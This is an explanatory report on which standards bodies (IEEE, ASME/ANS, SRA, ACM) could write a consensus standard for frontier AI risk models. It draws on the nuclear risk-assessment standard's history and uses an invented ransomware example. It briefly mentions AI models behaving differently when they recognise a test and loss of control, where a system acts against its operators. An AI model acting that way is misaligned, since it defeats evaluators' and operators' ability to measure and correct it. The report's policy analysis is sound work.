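# Which Standards Bodies Could Write a Consensus Standard for AI Risk Models

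## What is a consensus standard for AI risk models?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that build these models and the governments that regulate them want to know how likely a given system is to help cause severe harm, such as a crippling cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. A risk model is a structured estimate of that likelihood and the size of the harm, based on scenarios, data and expert judgement. A consensus standard for risk models would be a document that sets out what analysts must do before anyone relies on their estimates, approved by substantial agreement among the people it affects.

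No consensus standard for AI risk models exists, and lawmakers have made rules without one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and on the current rules: the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the safety commitments that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. All three recommend that developers assess severe risks but leave the method largely open. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU Act promise to use "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define the term and experts do not agree on a definition.

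### A worked example

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, calculates risk by multiplying three terms: how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. It first estimates a baseline without AI, then the "uplift", the change that AI brings.

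The example here keeps that structure, but every number in it is invented. Suppose that criminal groups attack mid-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An AI company wants to know how much damage its new model would add in a year:

added yearly damage = attack attempts per year × change in success rate due to the AI × damage per successful attack

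Two analysts set to work.

| Invented input | Analyst A | Analyst B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Success rate without AI | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Success rate with AI | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.8 |
| Change in success rate | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $8 million | 4 |
| Added yearly damage | $10 million | $1 billion | 100 |

Both analysts are careful, but they make different assumptions. A counts the attempts that victims reported to the police, while B multiplies that figure by five because many victims don't report. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. A thinks the model helps with one step, writing a convincing email, and raises the chance of that step succeeding by a quarter. This raises the attack's chance of success from 2% to 2.5% (2% × 1.25).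 B thinks the model helps with two steps, breaking in and moving through the victim's network, and raises the chance of each by half, which brings the attack's chance of success to 4.5% (2% × 1.5 × 1.5). A includes the cost of the ransom and repairs, and B adds the cost of weeks of lost trade.

A and B differ by at most a factor of five on each input to the formula, but their results differ by a factor of one hundred. If the company had promised to withhold any model that added more than $100 million of damage a year, it would release this one based on A's figure and withhold it based on B's.

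Even the formula is a choice, since it allows for AI changing only the success rate. If AI also draws in new criminals, so that B's attempts rise from 5,000 to 6,000, B has to subtract the total damage without AI (5,000 × 2% × $8 million, or $800 million) from the total with AI (6,000 × 4.5% × $8 million, or $2.16 billion). The result is $1.36 billion.

Gaps of this kind also occur between estimates from real models, though the measured ones are smaller. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. For one of them, ransomware against small firms, the study compared nine human specialists with a language model prompted to answer as five different specialists. The language model's probabilities for the attack steps were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number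 of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower, and the estimates of total risk differed in places by more than a factor of ten. Both groups filled in the same model from the same baseline, whereas A and B also chose their own data and their own definition of damage, which explains much of their hundredfold gap. Murray et al. advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

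### What the standard would cover

A standard could require both analysts to justify their figures in a form that a third analyst can check, though it could not settle whether 1,000 attempts or 5,000 is right. The example shows roughly where those requirements would apply.

On scope, each would have to state which attackers, victims and kinds of damage the model counts and which it omits. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model covering only some scenarios tends to give a lower bound, which is useful for comparing safeguards but a poor basis for showing that a system stays under a limit. On evidence, B would have to justify the multiplier for unreported attacks, and both would have to explain how they got from the AI's test scores to the odds that a step succeeds. On expert judgement, they would have to record whom they asked, how they chose them and how they combined the answers. These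 requirements matter in practice. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One of the nine gave a figure for the world with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Uncertainty is harder to handle. B's multiplication treats an AI model's help with the two steps as independent, but a model that is good at breaking into a network is probably also good at moving through it. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be correlated, and according to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that none are. They also warn that where data are thin, small changes in assumptions can change the result a lot, so a standard would presumably require ranges and a test of how much the result changes when the inputs do.

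Peer review and documentation matter more for AI risk models than for models in older fields. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but there is no such record for an AI-assisted catastrophe that has not happened, so outside review and complete documentation have to partly replace a track record. How much rigour a model needs also depends on the decision it informs, and nuclear engineers built this principle into the standard for their own risk models.

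People who disagree about technique can still agree on what an analyst should tell the reader, so a standard may be possible even though the field has no agreed methods. A standard that prescribed one technique would be premature, because the workshop's participants expected the field to need several models side by side. Approval under any standard could still give estimates more credibility than they deserve.

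A consensus standard for AI risk models differs from a general risk-management framework, which describes how an organisation should handle risk as a whole. The best known framework is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which an organisation sets its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the AI versions of such frameworks, including ISO/IEC 23894, mostly date from before general-purpose AI and address narrower systems. It separately lists IEC 31010, which gives guidance on choosing risk-assessment techniques. A company could follow all of these documents using either A's risk model or B's.

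A test method is much narrower. It is a repeatable way to measure one thing. For example, Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises on which evaluators score an AI model. Such scores help to show whether a capability exists, but they do not measure how often anyone would use it or how much damage would follow. The missing standard would cover the risk model, which takes in test results and produces an estimate for the company's risk-management process.

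### What makes it a consensus standard

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American standards. Its *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) defines consensus as substantial agreement among the parties with a direct and material interest, which means "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". Consensus also requires the group to consider all views and objections and try to resolve them. In February 2026, ANSI (2026) reminded its accredited developers that the 2025 edition remains in force unchanged.

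To meet that definition, the developer must let anyone with a direct and material interest take part. It may not impose undue financial barriers, require voters to belong to any organisation, or unreasonably restrict voting based on technical qualifications. It must announce the project and put the draft out for public comment. It must try to resolve each objection that comes with reasons, and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. It must report unresolved objections to the voting group, whose members may then change their votes. Objectors who think the developer broke its procedures can appeal.

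Under the balance rule, no interest category should make up more than a third of the group voting on a safety-related standard, or a majority of the group voting on any other standard. A standard for AI risk models would presumably count as safety-related, though a company could argue that it governs calculations rather than products. Members generally fall into the category of their employer or sponsor, and they must disclose outside funding that could change it.

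The cap is flexible. ANSI calls it the "historical" criterion and says that a process "should" have balance. A group that exceeds the cap must seek more members, unless ANSI has approved a different formula for it. The ban on dominance is mandatory, so no interest may use superior strength or leverage to shut out fair consideration of other views. But nobody has to test for dominance until someone complains in writing.

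ANSI's example of a voting rule requires a majority of the group to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. In a group of 30, the cap allows AI companies at most ten seats. If everyone votes and the other 20 members approve, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds over the companies' objection. If one of the 20 abstains or doesn't vote, approval drops to 19 of 29, just under two-thirds, and the companies can block the standard.

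Other standards bodies have their own rules. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies between bodies, sometimes dramatically. The American rules therefore serve as a yardstick for the other candidates but do not bind them.

The alternatives differ from a consensus standard mainly in who decides. A company policy is written by one firm, which can change it alone. Most large AI developers have published a policy of this kind, called a safety framework, that sets the capability levels at which they will add safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. It credits the frameworks with agility and attention to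 dangers specific to frontier AI, but finds that they often leave implicit how the company defines risk, why it chose its thresholds, and how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. A and B differed on these same points.

Officials issue government guidelines, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and may consult widely but make the final decisions. An industry code is an agreement among firms, and outsiders may comment on it but cannot vote. Either might be better written than a consensus standard, because the consensus procedure ensures that objections are heard, but the resulting technical judgement may still be poor. A consensus standard gains legal force only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it.

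### Three kinds of expertise

Writing the standard would require quantitative risk analysts and specialists in frontier AI evaluation, two groups that rarely meet. The risk analysts know how to build chains of events, combine expert estimates and carry uncertainty through to the result. They would ask analyst B whether the two steps are independent. The evaluation specialists know how to interpret a test score, which depends on whether the model saw the exercises in training, whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how much better it does with tools. They would ask both analysts how they turned a score into a 25% or 50% improvement.

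The remaining kind of knowledge is knowledge of the threats, which spans several professions. A cybersecurity specialist could judge whether victims really leave four in five attacks unreported. A biologist has far fewer cases to work from, although Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk. For loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, there are no comparable past cases to count.

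Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' study thought that good estimates require experts in both the threat and AI development, and that few people have both kinds of expertise. This shortage would affect a committee drafting a standard as much as it affects a study.

### Five tests for an author

Five tests help to compare the bodies that might take the job.

Speed is the time from the start of a project to a document that analysts can use, and the time to each revision. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) supports standards but says that setting them is often slow compared with AI. Revision time matters because a standard written for this year's tests may not fit next year's. ANSI's ordinary schedule allows five years between reviews, though standards developers may opt for continuous maintenance. In defined circumstances, they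 may also issue a provisional standard that lasts at most two years.

The expertise criterion is whether a body already has, or could plausibly recruit, all three kinds of specialist. A committee strong in only one of these areas would probably write a standard with gaps that its members could not see.

Openness depends on who can join, comment and vote in practice, including civil-society groups and independent researchers. Formal rules alone don't ensure this, because drafting takes years of unpaid time. In its training material for standards developers, ANSI (2025) says consumers have insight into acceptable levels of risk, but it does not require anyone to fund their participation. Some standards developers do pay for it, and ANSI runs a fund that helps.

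International legitimacy is the willingness of regulators and companies outside a standards body's home country to accept its standard. It matters because frontier models have users in many countries, and a developer that faced a different standard in each market would have to defend several risk models.

Exposure to capture is the chance that the firms a standard is meant to bind end up controlling it. They can do so visibly, through seats and votes, or less visibly, by funding the work, writing the first draft, or holding data that nobody else has. This test is in tension with the test for expertise, because many of the people who know best how frontier models are tested work for the companies that build them. A body that excluded them would struggle to write a competent standard, but one that relied on them would have to show that others could still overrule them.

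## How did nuclear engineers write theirs?

Nuclear engineers have had a consensus standard for risk models since 2002. Two American professional societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), publish it together. It covers probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that breaks accidents into chains of events and assigns a probability to each event. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency pumps then fail once in 1,000 attempts. That chain damages the reactor core about once in a million years. The analyst calculates the frequency of every other chain in the same way and adds them all up to get the plant's core damage frequency.

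### The risk studies that came first

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, finished its first PRA, the Reactor Safety Study, soon after it was created in 1975. Many engineers disliked the approach. In his history *PRA-based risk management*, Garrick, one of the method's developers, writes that their resistance had weakened by then but not disappeared.

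By the late 1990s, all American nuclear plant operators had sent the NRC their own risk studies, and the results varied. In its 1999 letter *Proposed ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the NRC, attributed some of the variation to the operators' different analytical tools. The NRC's staff had also found some operators' assumptions unacceptable and asked those operators to improve their analyses.

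The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, gave a harsher verdict in an August 2000 report subtitled "Failing the Grade". Its representative, David Lochbaum, defended the report at a meeting recorded in Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000). He argued that similar plants reported different risks for no clear reason, and that nothing stopped an operator from adjusting its inputs until a risky change looked safe. The panel's vice chairman agreed that some operators had chosen optimistic figures when they could, but asked whether this had ever led the NRC to a wrong decision. Lochbaum had no example and said he had not looked for any. Another panel member said that two teams modelling the same plant would always get different results, and that the difference was a healthy sign of the uncertainty in the answer.

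By then the NRC had committed itself to using these models. In its August 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the agency undertook to use PRA more, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement its deterministic rules, which set fixed requirements regardless of how likely an accident is. The NRC had still not revised that statement a quarter of a century later, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021). Guidance from the NRC (1998) explained how an operator could use PRA results to support a change to the terms of its licence. Operators did not have to use PRA, but it could now help them change their licences, so the NRC needed to know which models to trust.

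The industry had started checking the models itself. Utilities with boiling-water reactors, working through an owners' group, devised a process in which reviewers visited a plant and graded its PRA. That process grew into the *Industry PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2006) from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The NEI sent the first version to the NRC in April 2000. According to the NEI's *Follow-On Peer Review Process* (2005), every American plant had by then put its basic model through a peer review.

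### Drafting, 1998 to 2002

The regulator asked for a standard. Shirley Ann Jackson (1999), in *ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a speech she gave as the NRC's chair, traced the request to a decision about eighteen months earlier, when the Commission told its staff to prefer working with professional societies on standards to writing new rules. A recent federal law also pushed agencies to do this. ASME volunteered and began work in January 1998.

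Some people doubted that ASME could meet the NRC's schedule, so the society used a redesigned procedure. A project team of experts wrote the text and published it early for comment. A separate committee, balanced so that no sector dominated, would vote on the result. The team released a draft in February 1999, thirteen months after the work began.

At a hearing transcribed in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), ASME's representatives reported that the draft standard had drawn 49 responses containing well over 2,000 comments and suggestions. Many commenters found the draft too prescriptive for the wide range of models and uses it had to serve. Commenters also wanted credit for the peer reviews that plants had already been through. The team reorganised the requirements by how demanding the intended use was and linked them to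 the matching criteria in the industry's reviews. It also removed a mandatory database of generic data, because the voting committee thought it didn't belong in a standard.

In 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards praised the drafters for not prescribing methods where experts disagreed on the choice. It also noted that an analyst could therefore meet every requirement and still produce a poor PRA. That was why the draft also required peer review. The committee repeated the warning in *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), saying that models of widely varying quality could meet the standard, so the NRC's staff would still have to judge each one case by case.

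In June 2000 ASME hoped to finish the standard by about the end of the year. The NRC had pressed for speed at the start, but in January 2001 Thadani (2001), the head of its research office, urged ASME to put the next draft through another round of public comment, as the Commissioners wished. ASME issued the standard on 5 April 2002, more than four years after it started, according to the NRC.

### One standard from two societies

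The 2002 standard covered accidents that begin inside the plant while it runs at full power, but left out fires. ANS planned standards for fires, for external events such as earthquakes, and for accidents at low power or during shutdown. The two societies had coordinated informally since 1998, according to ANS. In 2004 their boards agreed to form a coordinating committee, which became the Joint Committee on Nuclear Risk Management (Wakefield, 2018, *2018 Status of "Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment"*). ANSI approved the combined standard on 2 February 2009.

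ANSI approved a substantial revision of the standard on 11 May 2022, after the joint committee and both societies' boards had passed it (Schroeder, 2022, *The Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment standard for nuclear power plant applications*). The current edition, announced in March 2024, makes mostly editorial corrections to that text (ANS, 2024). It covers hazards from inside and outside a plant running at power, and the only hazards it explicitly excludes are deliberate acts such as sabotage and terrorism.

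That exclusion matters for AI because cyberattacks and biological weapons involve people who mean to cause harm and can adapt to defences. The nuclear standard is a precedent for modelling accidents, but much less so for modelling attacks. The joint committee has since turned to the subject, and an organisation chart from October 2024 lists a working group on risk-informed security (ANS, 2024).

### How the joint committee works

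The joint committee's operating guide, ANS (2023), sets a preferred limit of 35 members. Each member should attend at least three-quarters of the committee's meetings and take part in three-quarters of its ballots.

Every member belongs to two interest classes, one from ASME's list and one from ANS's. ASME's list includes designers, manufacturers, utilities, regulators, laboratories, educators and a general-interest class. ANS's classes are owners, vendors, architect-engineers and constructors, government agencies, national laboratories, universities, standards societies and independent individuals, and ANS applies the one-third cap to each of them. Consultants go into the class of the clients they serve, and NEI staff count as owners, so a utility can't gain extra votes by sending its consultant or trade association under another label.

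On a committee of 35, the cap is 11 seats per class. Owners, vendors and architect-engineers count as separate classes, so together they could hold 33 of the 35 seats without breaking the ANS rule. The cap prevents the utilities, but not the nuclear industry as a whole, from outvoting everyone else. The regulator's presence partly offsets this. In July 2022 the NRC (2022) nominated its own staff to the main committee, the executive committee, the group that handles interpretations and several writing groups. The letter went to the committee's two chairs, one of whom ran a consultancy and the other worked for the reactor maker GE Hitachi.

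The committee votes on a proposed standard, and the public reviews it through ANSI. The committee's secretary must then send ANS's Standards Board the vote tally, a summary of unresolved disapprovals, the project team's replies and the public comments. The board decides whether to certify the standard.

Negative votes can also hold up a standard for years. ANS authorised work on the shutdown standard in October 2003, and ballots on it failed in 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2013. After the 2008 ballot, the volunteers writing it answered more than 1,000 comments. Wakefield, who chaired the writing group, reports that people took the number of comments partly as a sign that specialists disagreed about whether they needed the standard and what it should cover.

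In 2014 the joint committee approved the shutdown text for trial use, which lets analysts test requirements on real plants before the committee makes them final. The committee also approved trial standards for the later stages of PRA, which go beyond damage to the core. In 2014 it approved one for Level 2, which estimates how often radioactive material escapes from the plant, and in 2017 one for Level 3, which estimates the consequences. The Level 2 document, ASME/ANS (2015), carries a notice that it is not an American National Standard and must go through public review before it can become one. The committee extended the Level 2 trial from 24 months to 36, and the three-year shutdown trial to the end of 2018.

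For reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, the NRC ran its own trial. The societies issued a PRA standard for these designs in February 2021, and the NRC endorsed it in March 2022 through a trial guide with a two-year term, which ended in May 2024. In August 2026 the NRC (2026) reissued the guide, with minimal changes, for further trial use.

When users ask what a requirement in a current standard means, an interpretations group drafts an answer and votes on it. The group has at least six people, five of them technical members who know the standard well. The co-chairs must agree to the answer, and ANS's Standards Board must approve it. The full committee has five working days to object, and the group may not issue the answer while an objection is unresolved. ASME has reason to be careful with interpretations. In the 1982 Hydrolevel case, the US Supreme Court held it liable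 for a misleading interpretation of its boiler code that allies of Hydrolevel's competitor had helped to write.

### Who writes, who endorses and who checks

The NRC gives the standard its weight through Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (third revision, 2020). Under the guide, a plant's basic PRA is acceptable only if it satisfies the NRC's own technical position, the consensus standard and a peer review. The NRC endorses the standard "with staff exceptions and clarifications", which means its staff go through the text and say where they read a requirement differently. Sandia National Laboratories hosts a database of the staff's position on each clause, with entries such as "no objection" and "clarification".

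Peer reviewers compare a plant's PRA with the standard's requirements and record its strengths and weaknesses. In return for following the guide, an operator gets a lighter review from the NRC, whose reviewers skip the in-depth examination of the basic model and concentrate on its key assumptions and the weaknesses that the peer reviewers found.

Operators may use another method if they can justify it, but the rules are stricter for new plants. The holder of a combined licence, which covers building and running a plant, must have a PRA that covers every type of accident and operating mode for which an endorsed consensus standard exists one year before the plant first loads fuel. The holder must then upgrade the PRA every four years. When a private committee writes a standard with a wider scope and the NRC endorses it, these operators' legal duties expand.

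The NRC tested this arrangement before settling on it. In February 2004 it issued the guide, *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (NRC, 2004), for trial use. Between June 2004 and March 2005, NRC staff and contractors visited five plants to see how well the standard, the guide and the operators' self-assessments worked, and the NRC published a revised guide in January 2007 (NRC, 2007). Its endorsements have not always kept up with the standard. The second revision of the guide appeared in March 2009, a month after ANSI approved the combined standard. But the third, in December 2020, still endorsed that 2009 edition, which the societies had amended in 2013.

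Capability categories match the rigour of the model to the decision. The original standard had three, and reviewers apply them to each requirement separately, so a PRA can reach a high category in one part and a low one in another. In the trial version of the shutdown standard, for example, analysts may group similar plant conditions to save work. Under Category I they can keep the grouping, but under Categories II and III they must reconsider it if early results suggest that it hides an important source of risk. Mario Bonaca, a member of the advisory panel, objected in 2000 that a simple model can miss the very dependency that makes it too simple. The 2022 edition dropped the most demanding category.

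### Which conditions were necessary

The engineers needed a regulator that wanted the standard. Only the NRC could offer operators a lighter review in exchange for a better model, and it also requested the standard, set the deadline and supplied some of the drafters. But its support was not enough by itself. In March 1999 Jackson asked for a draft covering the missing parts, including shutdown, within a year. ANS did not authorise the shutdown standard until more than four years later, and in 2018 that standard was still in trial use.

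The dozens of existing plant models helped, though fewer would probably have been enough. They revealed the variation that made a standard worth having, and they gave commenters practical experience to draw on. But the societies also wrote a standard for newer reactor types that no American utility was operating in 2021. They could adapt the requirements for ordinary reactors, an advantage that a field writing its first standard would lack. Some complete models are probably necessary, because without them nobody can tell whether analysts can meet the requirements.

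Shared failure data helped. By 2000 the industry had databases of equipment failures and human errors, though Lochbaum complained that it had none for design defects. Analysts need such data to produce credible numbers, but ASME was able to publish its standard after removing the generic database from it.

The engineers had to agree on the framework of the method. Everyone involved accepted that a PRA starts with initiating events, follows them through the plant's systems and the operators' actions, and ends in a frequency of core damage, so reviewers could argue about details, such as the panel's 1999 warning about backup systems. Suppose that engineers test two pumps at the same time, and that each pump's chance of being out of order then climbs steadily from zero to 2% before the next test. Each is unavailable 1% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a 1 in 10,000 chance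 that both are out of order at once. The true average is a third higher, about 1.33 in 10,000, because both pumps are most likely to be out of order at the same time, just before the next test.

Expert judgement was less settled, and the panel criticised that part of the draft most. It said the draft favoured one approach, left the levels of consensus among experts undefined, and set no requirements for combining experts' answers, a step it called crucial. Some weakness there was tolerable in a nuclear standard, because analysts of core damage did not commonly use formal expert judgement, but AI risk models depend on it for many of their main inputs.

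The standard also needed a profession that worked across competing firms. The project team in June 2000 included people from GE and Westinghouse, which sold rival reactors, along with a consultant to the utilities' research institute and a member of the NRC's staff. They took part as individual experts and did not speak for ASME. The standard leaves so many choices to analysts that it works only if enough qualified people can judge other people's models and have permission to see them. By 2024, the joint committee, which has 35 seats, could draw on more than 200 professionals from four continents. Before the 2002 standard came out, the owners' groups had sent reviewers into most of the country's plants.

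## Could IEEE or another professional society do the same for AI?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the society most likely to try. It is a worldwide body of engineers and computer scientists that publishes the standards behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), holds ANSI accreditation, as ASME and ANS do, and already has a committee for AI.

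### How IEEE approves a standard

An IEEE project begins when one of the society's standards committees files a Project Authorization Request and the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it. The authorisation lasts four years under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, and the project may lapse if the committee doesn't request an extension.

A working group then writes the draft, using either the individual or the entity method. Under the individual method, members must act on their own qualifications and experience, and only the group's officers have to pay for membership. Under the entity method, the members are organisations, such as companies, universities and government agencies, which must join IEEE SA and may instruct their representatives. Organisations that haven't joined can watch meetings, but they can't obtain drafts and may speak only if the chair allows it.

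The choice would matter for AI if, for example, a draft required companies to let outsiders review their risk models. In an individual working group, a safety researcher from an AI company could support that requirement against her employer's wishes, but as her employer's representative she would probably have to oppose it. Her employer might pay for her time and travel even in an individual group, so IEEE requires every participant to disclose who funds their participation.

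Once the draft is ready, a separate ballot group votes on it. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* opens this group to anyone with an interest who pays the fees required to vote. No interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. Individuals choose their own category based on their technical background, which may not match their employer's interest. ANS is stricter because it puts consultants in the same category as their clients.

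At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions. Of those who vote yes or no, at least 75% must approve, and a no vote counts only if the voter gives reasons. In a ballot group of 60 where everyone votes yes or no, 16 no votes with reasons defeat the draft, because 44 approvals out of 60 is only 73%. AI companies with the maximum 20 seats could therefore block a standard by themselves. Under the two-thirds rule that ANSI gives as an example, those 20 votes would not be enough if everyone else approved. Low turnout and abstentions can let a minority of the group approve a draft. If 45 of the 60 return a ballot and 13 of them abstain, 24 approvals are enough, which is 40% of the group.

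IEEE's ban on dominance might limit such a block. The ban covers any party with enough leverage to hinder a standard's progress, and the default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with that party as one. IEEE's committees must watch for dominance themselves, whereas ANSI's rules call for a test only after a written complaint. It is unclear how the Standards Board would treat rival companies that each objected for its own reasons.

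People outside the ballot group have 60 days to comment on the first ballot draft, which they must buy to read, and the working group must answer their comments. Anyone a standard would harm can appeal on procedural grounds, but not against a technical decision.

IEEE also issues trial-use standards, which last at most three years, and recommends them for technologies so new that the concepts have to develop along with the technology. AI risk models fit that description. However, IEEE does not interpret its standards. Analysts applying a first AI standard would probably have more questions than nuclear engineers do, but unlike them would have no interpretations group to ask. IEEE's policy avoids the kind of liability ASME incurred in the Hydrolevel case, but analysts would have to settle disputed wording themselves until the next revision.

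### What IEEE has written about AI risk

IEEE came to AI mainly through ethics. In comments to NIST on its AI Risk Management Framework, IEEE SA stressed the cultural context behind legal norms and recommended its own publication, *Ethically Aligned Design*. The IEEE 7000 series of standards takes the same approach. IEEE 7000 gives engineers a process for handling ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems. The series is still growing. In February 2026 IEEE SA (2026) approved a recommended practice on AI companions that imitate empathy, and a standard on AI literacy followed later that year. This work helps designers identify which values to consider, but it doesn't give analysts a method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

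The IEEE project closest in subject is P3396, a recommended practice for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. The P marks an unfinished project, and a recommended practice gives advice instead of mandatory requirements. IEEE SA authorised it on 21 September 2023, so its four-year term ends in September 2027. In June 2025, AI Standards Hub's *IEEE P3396*, an entry in a British database of AI standards, still listed it at the pre-draft stage. It does not appear in the lists of standards that IEEE SA approved between February and September 2026.

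The project's leaders and their colleagues have published the thinking behind it in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês et al., 2025). They start from the usual formula for risk, probability times severity, but then use categories instead of numbers. They sort the outputs of AI systems into four types: content that people take as a direct observation, such as a fake video; factual claims; advice or plans for action; and "control tokens", such as passwords and commands, that act directly on a computer system. For each type they list the typical harms and the duties of developers, deployers, users and regulators. They suggest that a standard could turn this into a checklist. If a system gives advice on decisions, for example, its operator should provide oversight and audit it for fairness.

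In the ransomware example, the checklist would prompt the company to take two sensible precautions: filtering out dangerous code and restricting what its model can do on other systems. But it would not require the company to estimate how many attacks take place, how far the AI raises their success rate, or how uncertain the answer is. Analysts A and B could both complete it and still arrive at $10 million and $1 billion.

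Loss of control fits the framework even less well. Tong and colleagues deliberately treat AI systems as tools so that a human is accountable at every step. That helps to assign blame after an accident, but it does little to help an analyst estimate how likely a system is to act against its operators.

The paper's five signatories, who include the chair of IEEE's AI standards committee, also give some idea of who takes part. Three list university posts, one of them at an astrophysics institute, and none lists a post at an AI company or in quantitative risk analysis. The final text could be more demanding, since a working group may know more than its leaders. The paper also carries a disclaimer that it is not an IEEE standard and represents only its signatories' views.

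Other IEEE projects touch on severe harm without measuring it. IEEE SA authorised P3395, the *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques* for AI models, on the same day as P3396. P3395 lists malicious use and "rogue AI's" among the risks it addresses and plans a strategy for reducing them, but its scope does not mention estimating their likelihood. P3953, a project on chat applications authorised in February 2026, excludes users' attempts to commit cyberattacks or create weapons, the harms that frontier risk models mostly deal with.

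Two more cover how well organisations and systems meet general principles. The method in IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group* gives an AI system seven scores, for qualities such as transparency, accountability and privacy. A buyer could use the scores to compare products, but none is a probability of harm. IEEE 2863, approved in 2026, covers how organisations govern AI, and StandICT.eu's *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes its content as governance criteria and process steps.

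P3867, which IEEE SA (2026) authorised between June and September 2026, comes closest to a numerical standard. It covers "risk quantification" where people and AI systems work together in medicine, but it is still only a project. Judging by their published scopes, none of these documents sets requirements for a quantitative estimate of severe harm from frontier AI.

IEEE does have people who work on such estimates, but in a different part of the society. Its nuclear power committee has just revised a guide to reliability analysis and begun revising another on how to include human error in PRA. IEEE's bylaws let committees that share an interest in a standard form a joint committee, so the nuclear and AI committees could work on one together. The projects the AI committee started or finished in 2026 are on other subjects, including language models for smart homes, data for mineral exploration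 and the management of food waste in schools.

### Other societies

ASME and ANS are accredited and have the most relevant experience, but they lack specialists in AI evaluation. Their standard has also given them little practice in modelling attackers and combining expert judgements, both of which AI risk models need. Their members work in the nuclear industry and might reasonably object to spending years on another industry's problem. The two societies could more plausibly contribute people and a template than lead the work.

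The Society for Risk Analysis (SRA) draws its members from health, environmental science, engineering and the social sciences. That range suits AI better than experience in a single industry, because SRA members study how to question experts and combine their answers. But the SRA is a scholarly society that publishes a journal and holds conferences. It appears not to be an ANSI-accredited developer, so it would have to set up voting, comment and appeal procedures or use a partner's. It also has few people who test frontier models.

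Many AI researchers publish at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, but quantitative risk analysis is not its field. The ACM has a code of ethics and issues policy statements, but it too appears to lack accreditation.

A new joint committee could combine these strengths. It would need an accredited host, and IEEE fits best because individuals can join its working groups for free and it already uses the individual method the committee would need. The SRA, ASME and ANS could nominate risk analysts, and ACM could nominate researchers who evaluate AI systems. This is the most credible version of the society model because neither IEEE's AI committee nor any of the other societies has all the necessary people by itself.

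The nuclear precedent suggests that building a consensus standard takes time. ASME and ANS took eleven years to get from informal coordination to a combined standard, even though they worked in the same industry. An AI committee would also start without funding, staff or a regulator waiting for the result.

### Is the society model suited to AI?

The best argument for a professional society is that its members take part as individuals, as the drafters of the nuclear standard did. IEEE's individual method requires this, and IEEE (2024) gives any interested person who meets its requirements the right to state a position and have it considered. An independent researcher could therefore take part on equal terms with a company's specialist, at least formally.

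Engineering societies also tend to start from the method. A committee of risk analysts would probably first ask what makes an estimate sound, and only later which products it applies to. IEEE's nuclear guides take this approach, but most of its AI projects do not. Accreditation is another advantage, because an accredited society doesn't have to design rules for balance, comment and appeal before it starts.

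The main objection is that knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies. They know how their unreleased models perform, which safeguards fail and how people try to misuse their products. A working group of outsiders might write requirements that are either impossible or trivial to meet. IEEE's meetings are open to all interested parties, so company staff could describe general lessons there but could hardly present confidential test results.

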